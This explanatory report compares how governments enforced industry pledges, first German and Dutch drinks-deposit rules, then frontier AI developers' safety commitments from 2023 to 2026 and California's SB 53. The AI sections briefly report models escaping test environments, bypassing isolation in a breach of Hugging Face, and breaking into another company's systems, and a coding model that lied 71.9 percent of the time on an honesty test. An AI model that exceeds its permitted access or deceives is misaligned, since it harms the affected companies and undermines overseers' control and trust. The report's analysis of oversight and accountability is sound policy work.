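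Large breweries, soft-drink makers and retailers sought an emergency court order in November 2000 to stop the government from publishing the results. The Berlin Administrative Court refused in August 2001, reasoning that the publication merely reported a fact and that companies could challenge the deposit rule itself afterwards. The higher court in Berlin held that the publication was an official act that companies could contest, but it rejected their appeal in February 2002 because they had not shown that the figures or the ordinance were probably unlawful. In June the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear the case, mainly because the companies had sought only emergency relief and had never brought a full lawsuit, although they had known since January 1999 what a second miss would mean. The government published the results in July.

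The companies lost in all three courts but probably gained time. Litigation cannot explain the whole delay, because the first follow-up survey had ended nine months before the companies went to court, and none of the courts ordered the government to wait.

The government also tried to amend the rule to require a deposit on all environmentally harmful drinks containers, regardless of quotas. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, blocked the amendment and backed an industry pledge. Under the pledge, companies would sell at least 24.5 billion litres a year in environmentally favourable containers. They would pay up to 500 million marks (about €256 million) if the volume in refillables fell below 21.5 billion litres two years running.

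These terms were generous to the industry. Refillable containers held about 22 billion litres of drinks in 1998, when the industry was already below its quota, so the penalty would have applied only if that volume fell. The maximum payment was less than twice the €135 million that two ministries expected a deposit system to cost businesses each year. Germany's federation of consumer centres doubted the pledge would work, pointing out that self-regulation of drinks packaging had failed since 1991.

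The deadlock left the 1991 rule in force, and the deposit began on 1 January 2003 over the objections of the Bundesrat, the opposition parties and much of the retail trade. The best argument for a trigger clause is that opponents then need a majority to stop the penalty, as they did in Germany. Australia's government needed a majority to carry out its threat to regulate misinformation and did not have one. German companies still could not be sure of the outcome until the last few months. A court in Düsseldorf had found the deposit unlawful, while the Berlin court rejected another emergency application, from the Rewe group and more than 1,700 retailers.

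Some in the industry also supported the trigger. Many small and medium-sized breweries had invested in refillable bottles because they trusted the ordinance, while large competitors used cheaper single-use packaging to take business from them. The deposit applied only to single-use containers, so it largely spared the companies that had kept the refillable share up.

### The refillable share after the deposit

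The new deposit was 25 cents, or 50 cents for containers of 1.5 litres or more, compared with about 8 cents on a typical refillable bottle. The government's draft memorandum for the 2004 reform, *Begründung zum Entwurf Dritte Verordnung zur Änderung der Verpackungsverordnung*, argues that the deposit influenced the market far more than the threat of one had, and that it stabilised refillable systems.

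That judgment was premature. *Bundesweite Erhebung von Daten zum Verbrauch von Getränken in Mehrweggetränkeverpackungen* (Cayé, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the percentage sold in refillable containers for the drinks that have carried a deposit since 2003.

| Drink | 2004 | 2007 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | 87.8 | 85.2 | 82.9 | 78.5 |
| Water | 67.6 | 47.0 | 39.4 | 45.1 |
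| Soft drinks | 49.7 | 33.6 | 27.3 | 22.2 |
| All drinks under deposit since 2003 | 66.3 | 51.2 | 44.3 | 43.3 |

The figures in the table are comparable with each other, and they show that the refillable share fell by 15 percentage points in the three years after 2004. The original 72 percent quota is not directly comparable with them because it also covered drinks such as juice and wine. The newest overall figure, 34.5 percent for 2024, comes from *Bundesweite Erhebung von Daten zum Verbrauch von Getränken in Mehrweggetränkeverpackungen* (Cayé, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). It is not directly comparable either, because Germany extended the deposit to more drinks in 2022.

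The penalty probably failed because the deposit did not make single-use drinks more expensive for people who returned the container and got their 25 cents back. It made single-use bottles less convenient, but people already had to return refillable ones, so refillables were no more convenient. A tax on single-use containers would have cost customers money even if they returned the container.

Retailers also limited the burden. The 2004 draft memorandum describes "island solutions", in which a chain sold drinks in bottles of a slightly unusual shape and accepted only that shape back. The reform ended this by requiring shops to accept any deposit container made of a material they sold. Retailers keep most of the money from unreturned containers, according to the Bundesregierung's *Mehrwegquote bei Getränkeverpackungen und Recycling von Getränkekartons* (2025), though they also bear much of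 the cost of the return system. In the same document, opposition members of parliament cite a survey by the campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe which found that Aldi and Lidl, two of the largest discount chains, sold no drinks in refillable containers.

The deposit was much better at getting containers back. Germany reported separately collecting 91.76 percent of single-use plastic drinks bottles in 2023. That reduces litter and makes recycling easier. The government wanted both, but the trigger existed to protect refillables.

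The 1991 clause also made no allowance for new evidence. In 2000 Germany's environment agency published a study that found no clear environmental difference between drinks cartons and refillable glass bottles for still drinks. Under the old rule, fruit juice in cartons would nevertheless have carried a deposit from April 2005, because the refillable share for that type of drink had fallen too. The rule also had stranger results, such as a deposit on cans of cola but not on cans of rum and cola.

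In the 2004 reform, the government replaced the trigger with a direct duty to charge a deposit, and exempted cartons and juice. It wrote that the threat of a deposit alone was no longer enough to stabilise the share of environmentally favourable packaging. In the draft memorandum, it added that making the fillers and sellers of each type of drink jointly responsible for a quota had not worked as intended. As with the car makers, each company could leave the effort to others. German law still includes a refillable target, now 70 percent, but only as an aim. In December 2025, the federal government said businesses were mainly responsible for meeting it, and pointed to binding EU rules on reuse that apply from 2030.

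### The Dutch ultimatum on small bottles

The Dutch government announced its ultimatum in March 2018, after discussions with industry, local authorities, and environmental and consumer groups. Industry had until a final measurement in 2020 to recycle 90 percent of small plastic bottles and reduce their number in litter by 70 to 90 percent. If industry could show, with independent validation, that it had succeeded, the government would not introduce a deposit on small bottles. The Netherlands already had a voluntary deposit system for large bottles, which rarely ended up as litter.

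While industry worked on the targets, the government prepared the law. The decree it signed in March 2020 contained the deposit rules but did not bring them into force. A further royal decree could do that without new legislation. In September 2019 the government had also moved its decision forward to spring 2020. Industry had said it would need a year to build a return system, so waiting for the final measurement would have made the planned 2021 start impossible.

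The decision came on 24 April 2020. State Secretary Stientje van Veldhoven told parliament, in a letter that appears in the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Landelijk afvalbeheerplan* (2020), that monitoring showed too little progress in reducing the number of bottles in litter. The Dutch environment and transport inspectorate (ILT) had validated the monitoring. From 1 July 2021 customers would pay 15 cents on bottles smaller than one litre.

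Building the Dutch return system, for which industry had already commissioned a design, took the 14 months between the decision and the deposit. In Germany the same stage nominally took six months. The Dutch process was still far quicker overall, although it gave the minister more discretion than the German rule did. She could act on a clear trend, whereas the German government had to complete a survey, publish it and wait.

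Van Veldhoven set a similar ultimatum for drinks cans. Industry had until autumn 2021 to cut the number of cans in litter by 70 to 90 percent and collect 90 percent of cans separately. Instead, the number of cans in litter in 2021 was 21 percent higher than in 2016 and 2017. The legal duty to charge a deposit began on 31 December 2022, but customers started paying it only on 1 April 2023 because industry was not ready. That was about a year and a half after the target date, and most of the delay again came from setting up the return system.

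The Dutch threat may also have been more believable because the EU adopted a directive in 2019 that requires countries to collect 90 percent of plastic drinks bottles separately by 2029. Companies could see that some form of deposit was likely even if they passed the 2020 measurement. This makes it harder to say how much the trigger itself strengthened the government's resolve.

The threat of a deposit failed for both bottles and cans, because industry did not come close enough to either target to avoid it. Once imposed, the deposit worked better than the German penalty, because it gives people a direct reason not to throw a bottle away. Litter surveys found 41 percent fewer small bottles in the second half of 2021 than a year earlier, and 53 percent fewer in the first half of 2022 than in 2020. Both reductions were smaller than the 70 percent that industry had originally needed to achieve.

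### Enforcing the 90 percent target

Along with the deposit, the Dutch government made a collection target binding. Since 2022 each producer or importer has had to ensure the separate collection of 90 percent, by weight, of the plastic drinks bottles it sells. Companies meet this duty jointly through the packaging fund, now called Verpact. ILT therefore has an organisation to act against, which the Commission lacked when the car makers missed their target. However, the joint arrangement also spreads the cost of failure across all producers.

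Industry missed the target in the first year. On 21 March 2024 ILT notified Verpact that it intended to impose an order under penalty, a Dutch enforcement measure that requires an offender to correct a breach or pay a penalty (ILT, 2024). Even in its ideal scenario, Verpact did not expect to reach 90 percent until 2026. ILT imposed its orders in July. One set a penalty of €25,000 per missing return point for every four weeks of non-compliance, up to €135 million (de Volkskrant, 2024). Such an order is meant to change future conduct and does not punish past failures to meet the target.

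ILT issued another order in September 2025, telling Verpact to give consumers a stronger financial incentive to return containers, for example by raising the deposit. Verpact then presented a broad improvement plan, which satisfied the responsible state secretary. According to a ministry note from November (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2025), ILT saw the plan as a reason to amend its order. The regulator was therefore still negotiating how Verpact would comply almost three years after the end of the first year in which the target was missed.

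Part of the shortfall comes from how the government designed the rules. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Aanwijzing handhaving inzameldoelstelling kunststof drankflessen* (2025) notes that 14.5 percent of the plastic bottles under the collection target carry no deposit, because they contain juice or dairy drinks. Even if customers returned every deposit bottle, collection would reach only 85.5 percent unless companies also collected some of the others separately. The ministry told ILT to count only deposit bottles until 30 September 2026, which made the target fairer to Verpact but postponed dealing with the other bottles.

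The government had also let producers decide where people could return bottles, expecting the 90 percent target to make them provide enough places. By 2026 ILT was requiring 9,500 return points before 1 January 2027. Verpact said it already had more than 10,000, but EenVandaag's *Zijn er genoeg inzamelplekken voor statiegeld?* (2026) reports that the litter researcher Dirk Groot disputed the count. An additional return point may be at an existing location. A penalty for each missing point encourages Verpact to count generously, so ILT has to check each point as well as the total.

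Collection has improved slowly. In 2024 the Netherlands collected 77 percent of plastic bottles and 83 percent of cans. DutchNews' *More deposit bottles returned but still short of legal mandate* (2026) reports that Verpact expects collection to reach 78 percent of bottles and 86 percent of cans in 2026, so the industry will probably miss the bottle target for the fifth year in a row.

The Dutch cabinet now wants to regulate the return system more directly. In September 2026 it sent parliament a letter, *Innameplicht voor verkooppunten statiegeldverpakkingen* (Kabinet, 2026), about its plan to require shops that sell deposit containers to take them back. Germany has long required this, and its deposit is 25 cents, while the Dutch charge 15 cents on small bottles and cans. These differences may help explain why Germany collects more of its single-use bottles, though the two countries' figures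 do not cover exactly the same drinks.

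## Frontier AI pledges with no enforcer, 2023 to 2026

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, made promises to governments in 2023, 2024 and 2026 with no stated consequence for breaking them. German and Dutch drinks makers, by contrast, knew what would happen if they missed their targets. In 2025 xAI published its final safety framework 102 days after its own deadline, and Google released a leading model three weeks before publishing any safety documentation for it. Campaigners and journalists drew attention to both cases.

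### What the companies promised

Seven companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, made the first set of promises at the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies agreed to attack their own models to find dangerous flaws (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the learned numbers a thief could use to run a copy of the model. They also agreed to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on new models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

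The reporting commitment caused the most trouble later. It covers "all new significant model public releases within scope" and requires each report to include the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing, but it sets no deadline. In July 2023, a model was within scope if it was more powerful than any the industry had released. By September, the test was whether it was more powerful than the company's own best model (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

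*White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (PBS, 2023), an Associated Press report from the day of the announcement, noted that the pledges did not specify who would hold the companies accountable. The Biden administration presented the pledges as a first step towards binding law, and the companies intended them to last until regulations on the same issues took effect.

The British and South Korean governments announced a second set of promises on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. The sixteen original signatories included most of the large American developers, as well as Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and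 explain how the company would keep risks below them. If the company could not do so, it would "in the extreme" not develop or deploy the model at all. Under paragraph VIII, companies would also explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in assessing the risks.

These promises were easier to check because they included a date and a document anyone could look for, but they named no one to check them. They also let companies withhold some sensitive information, and change their approach as the science developed if they explained the change publicly. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the responsible British department, when asked when it would push for mandatory commitments, replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". It also cites a report that three of four developers had not yet given the UK's AI Safety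 Institute the early access to models that they had agreed to at a previous summit.

Many companies missed the Paris deadline or met it only in part. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found in February 2025 that most signatories had not fully kept the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks as of December 2025. Six of the original sixteen signatories are not on it: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Some could argue that they had no frontier model, since the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

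### xAI misses its own deadline

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework on 10 February 2025, just in time for the Paris summit. In the draft, xAI (2025) named several tests of dangerous knowledge but gave the pass marks as "X%", with example figures in brackets. The draft applied only to future models that were not yet in development. Since the Seoul text called for thresholds that someone could check, xAI had arguably broken that promise already. It then made a second, more precise one by announcing that it planned to release an updated version within three months.

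xAI missed that deadline, which passed on 10 May. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) credits the Midas Project with noticing. xAI gave no official explanation, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI Fails to Deliver Promised AI Safety Report*, AIChief's summary of another outlet's reporting. In July, xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without the safety report that other leading developers usually publish (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Its finished framework is dated 20 August (xAI, 2025).

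Under the finished version, xAI would deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. This limit was the same as the "<50%" given as an example in the February draft. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic risks the framework is supposed to address.

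About a week later, xAI released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9 percent of the time on MASK. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, reports that xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. Nobody had the authority to decide whether the limit applied, and xAI kept the model on the market during the dispute.

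The Seoul commitments gave the British and South Korean governments no power to demand the framework or to rule on what it meant. xAI later had a legal reason to keep one, because California's SB 53 makes such frameworks enforceable. In December 2025, xAI issued a new version, stating that it complied with that law (xAI, 2025).

### Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Google said that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The spokesperson did not answer questions about whether the British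 or American government institutes had tested the model.

Google published a six-page model card three weeks after the release. In May it said a fuller technical report would come with the final version of the model. A longer document appeared in late June, about three months after the public first gained access.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Sixty British parliamentarians had signed it, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the parliaments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The signatories accused Google of breaking paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments and called the release "a troubling breach of trust". They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for future safety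 reports, and say which outside bodies test each model and when.

Google denied any breach, saying in a statement quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It added that its models undergo checks by the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and other third parties, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception".

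Whether Google broke its word depends on the pledge. Neither text sets a deadline for publishing a report after a release, so Google could argue that it was slow but compliant. It also maintained that the March version was only experimental or a preview. That defence works better against the Seoul text, which refers to deployment, than against the White House text, which refers to public releases. Google could hardly argue that the model was too weak to be covered, given its own benchmark claims. OpenAI did make that argument in the same period, when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model".

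Paragraph VIII is the stronger ground for the complaint. For five months Google did not say publicly whether a government institute had tested the model. It answered that question in an August statement but gave no dates and did not explain what the institute had done. The letter may have prompted this limited disclosure, which would make it a modest success for public criticism.

The signatories acted as individual politicians and could not commit the British government to anything. Nolan mentions no official action against Google. In the United States, where Google had made the 2023 promise, the Trump administration had already rescinded Biden's executive order on AI and was signalling a lighter approach to regulation. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that lawmakers would have to write transparency rules that companies could not avoid.

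### Scoring the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how well all sixteen signatories had kept the White House commitments. They turned 30 phrases from the text into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase described. Two team members separately scored each of the 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

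Companies earned an average of 53 percent of the points. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13. Average scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
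| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outside reports of weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

The highest figure is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The average among the eight that do make them was 84 percent. The lowest figure, for protecting model weights, is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives 17 percent instead. That is the size of difference that one full score for Palantir would make, and such a score appears in the results table but not in the discussion.

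The study measures what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. Only the reporting commitment obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could guard its model weights carefully, say nothing about it for good security reasons, and score zero. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the commitments did not define success, so a company could also earn a point while doing things that worked against the promise. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues observe that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

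A good score was also a poor predictor of what a company would do next. Google satisfied six of the seven questions on public reporting at the end of 2024, but its next major release, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell short of that record.

The scores also cannot show whether the pledges changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. They recommend that future pledges state what evidence would prove completion, fit each company's role, and require regular public reports. They praise as a model a web page on which Anthropic had already matched each of its commitments to what it had done, although a company with such a page is still judging itself. Meta,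 for example, claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what was public.

### Anthropic rewrites its pause commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic changed a promise that it might otherwise have had to break. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to either have specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain dangerous capability. Gallagher reports that version 3.0 dropped the core commitment to pause development when the company could not meet its safety thresholds.

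Anthropic gave reasons for changing its policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, because acknowledging such capabilities could force a ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while rivals were "blazing ahead".

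Karnofsky points to a real drawback of strict promises. The company that makes the promise also runs the test that triggers it, so a harsher consequence gives it more reason to find that the model passed. An independent tester would reduce that problem without removing the promise. Kaplan describes a problem like the one the car makers faced, in which a company that shows restraint loses out while the others gain. Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in July 2024 that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient.

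Anthropic's removal of the pause from its own policy is hard to call a breach of the Seoul commitments, because the Seoul text allows a company's approach to evolve if it publishes its reasons, which Anthropic did. The removal is still in tension with the clause Anthropic had signed against developing or deploying a model whose risks it could not contain. An open revision leaves outsiders better informed than a promise the company has quietly stopped keeping, but for anyone who relied on the pause, the effect is much the same as a breach.

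Other companies have made similar changes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes an index by the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still received the highest grade, a C+. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and several of its reviewers share that view, which may have affected the grades, but anyone can check the finding by comparing the old and new policies.

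### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined both earlier pledges, did not sign.

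The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached systems outside their test environments. It asks developers of frontier models to establish four layers of control:

- Internal controls track a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
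- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

This design improves on the earlier pledges by giving particular people the job of looking for failures, but its weakness is that they all report inside the company. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices and that such safeguards do not always work. A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that the model behind a breach of the AI company Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

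Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanisms. Trump's list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI included the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, which has the most experience of punishing broken corporate promises. Five days later he put the FTC's chairman and the director of national intelligence in charge of a task force on AI, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The FTC could still use deception law if a signatory falsely told the public that it had hired an auditor, much as it did over Google's statement to Safari users.

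The original accord had no dates. The task force met the companies on 3 December, and *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, gives the deadlines they agreed on. The lists of companies from that meeting include SpaceX instead of xAI.

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
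| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for its internal controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Outsiders should be able to check the first two commitments fairly easily if the companies announce what they have done. The last is only an aim, so it will be unclear whether a company has broken it if its committee does not meet in time. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still have no completed audit a year later.

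### Speed and learning against weak enforcement

Supporters of voluntary pledges can point to their speed. In 2023 the White House wanted an immediate way to address AI risks while it pressed Congress for legislation, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023). Mustafa Suleyman, whose start-up Inflection was among the first signatories, said that such competitive companies would not have come together otherwise. Congress is still at an impasse more than three years later, so the federal government would probably have secured no promise at all if it had not accepted a weak one.

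Pledges also let companies try different methods and learn from them before a law requires one. In 2024 nobody knew which tests of a frontier model would prove useful, and the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that the technology still changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Ten of the original Seoul signatories published frameworks that no law then required. Lawmakers have since built on those frameworks in SB 53 and in the EU's GPAI Code, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the AI Act.

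The case against voluntary pledges is that they can improve a company's reputation without restraining it. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment may create the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing. Competition makes this worse, because a company that keeps a burdensome promise loses ground to those that do not. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks.

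The argument that pledges help others learn depends on the records that companies keep and share. Other developers and regulators learn little from a late framework or a six-page model card, and the scoring study found that outsiders often could not tell what a company had done. Regular reports in a common format would make the pledges more useful even without penalties, although a company can refuse those too, as Twitter did in Europe by leaving answers blank.

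The argument from speed is strongest when a law is coming. In 2023 the Biden administration promised to pursue one. The 2026 accord says only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and Trump still opposes federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026), so its report should arrive soon after the companies' January deadline. The task force could recommend legislation if the companies miss that deadline, but nobody has promised that it will.

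## California makes AI companies' own promises binding, 2026

When campaigners accused xAI and Google of breaking their safety pledges in 2025, no public authority had the power to decide whether the accusations were right. California's attorney general has had that power over the largest AI developers since 1 January 2026, when a state law known as SB 53 took effect. In February and again in September, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that noticed xAI's missed deadline, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not announced an SB 53 case over either accusation. On 16 November he sued OpenAI under much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, over a July incident in which its models broke into another company's systems.

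### What SB 53 requires

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those that also have annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" developers and have stricter duties. The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

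The California Legislature requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The Seoul commitments had already asked companies to publish such a document. California added the duty to comply with it, which lets the state punish a company for breaking a rule the company wrote itself.

The law requires a framework to cover certain topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards for models that reach them, the security of model weights, and the risks from models used only within the company. It does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough, so a company with a demanding framework has more to comply with than a competitor with a lax one.

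| Duty | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | Large developers | At all times, with a review every year |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones must add their risk assessments | By the day of release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
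| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times |
| Make no such statement about following the framework | Large developers | At all times |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the assessments in a transparency report are those the company carried out under its own framework. A company that already publishes this information in a model card, or system card, does not need a separate report.

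The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it, so a watchdog group that finds a breach can only publicise it. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. For companies of this size, even the original figure would have been small compared with the turnover-based fines of the EU's DSA.

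A company may change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The new version need not be as strict as the old one, so Anthropic could still lawfully drop a promise to pause development, as it did in February 2026, provided it published its reasons. Because it has 30 days to publish, a company could apparently also loosen a rule shortly before releasing a model and tell the public afterwards.

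The ban on misleading statements exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Legislators added this exception in the same revision that cut the penalty. It covers what a company says about its framework but does not excuse a failure to follow it. That distinction became relevant within six weeks of the law taking effect.

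### The first allegation: GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal system for classifying severe risks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, within days of the release, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

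The framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to keep them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. If that is true and the clause applied, OpenAI broke its duty to follow its framework, and its statement that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 could be a second violation.

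OpenAI answered that the clause did not apply. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

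One of the two disputes is about what the framework means. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI had an obvious interest in the narrower reading because it wanted to sell the model, and it published that reading only at the model's release. The Midas Project argues that a company that finds its own rules unclear should clarify them first.

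The other dispute is factual, and OpenAI could lose it even if its reading is correct. The company admits that it has no definitive measure of long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on autonomous-work benchmarks. The substitute tests may still have given the correct result for the newer model, but they are weak grounds for omitting safeguards that would otherwise apply.

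Under SB 53, OpenAI could have lawfully resolved the ambiguity by amending the framework and publishing its reasons. Instead, it put the narrower reading in a report on a single model, treating it as an explanation of the existing rule. If a court considered the narrower reading a material change, OpenAI would have had to publish a revised framework within 30 days.

If OpenAI honestly and reasonably believed its own reading of the ambiguous framework, the good-faith exception would probably protect its statement that it had complied, but it would not protect the release itself. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge might do the same with a framework, since otherwise a company could reduce its legal duties by writing an unclear framework.

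Bonta's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Nobody had the authority to settle the matter when xAI made a similar argument about Grok Code Fast 1. California has that authority in OpenAI's case, but it has not said publicly whether OpenAI's argument holds.

### The second allegation: missing risk tiers

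In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of SB 53. The company promised in the framework to assess every new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each kind of risk, and each tier would require particular safeguards.

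Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The group found in September that none of the three system cards mentioned a tier or contained a section matching any of the four categories.

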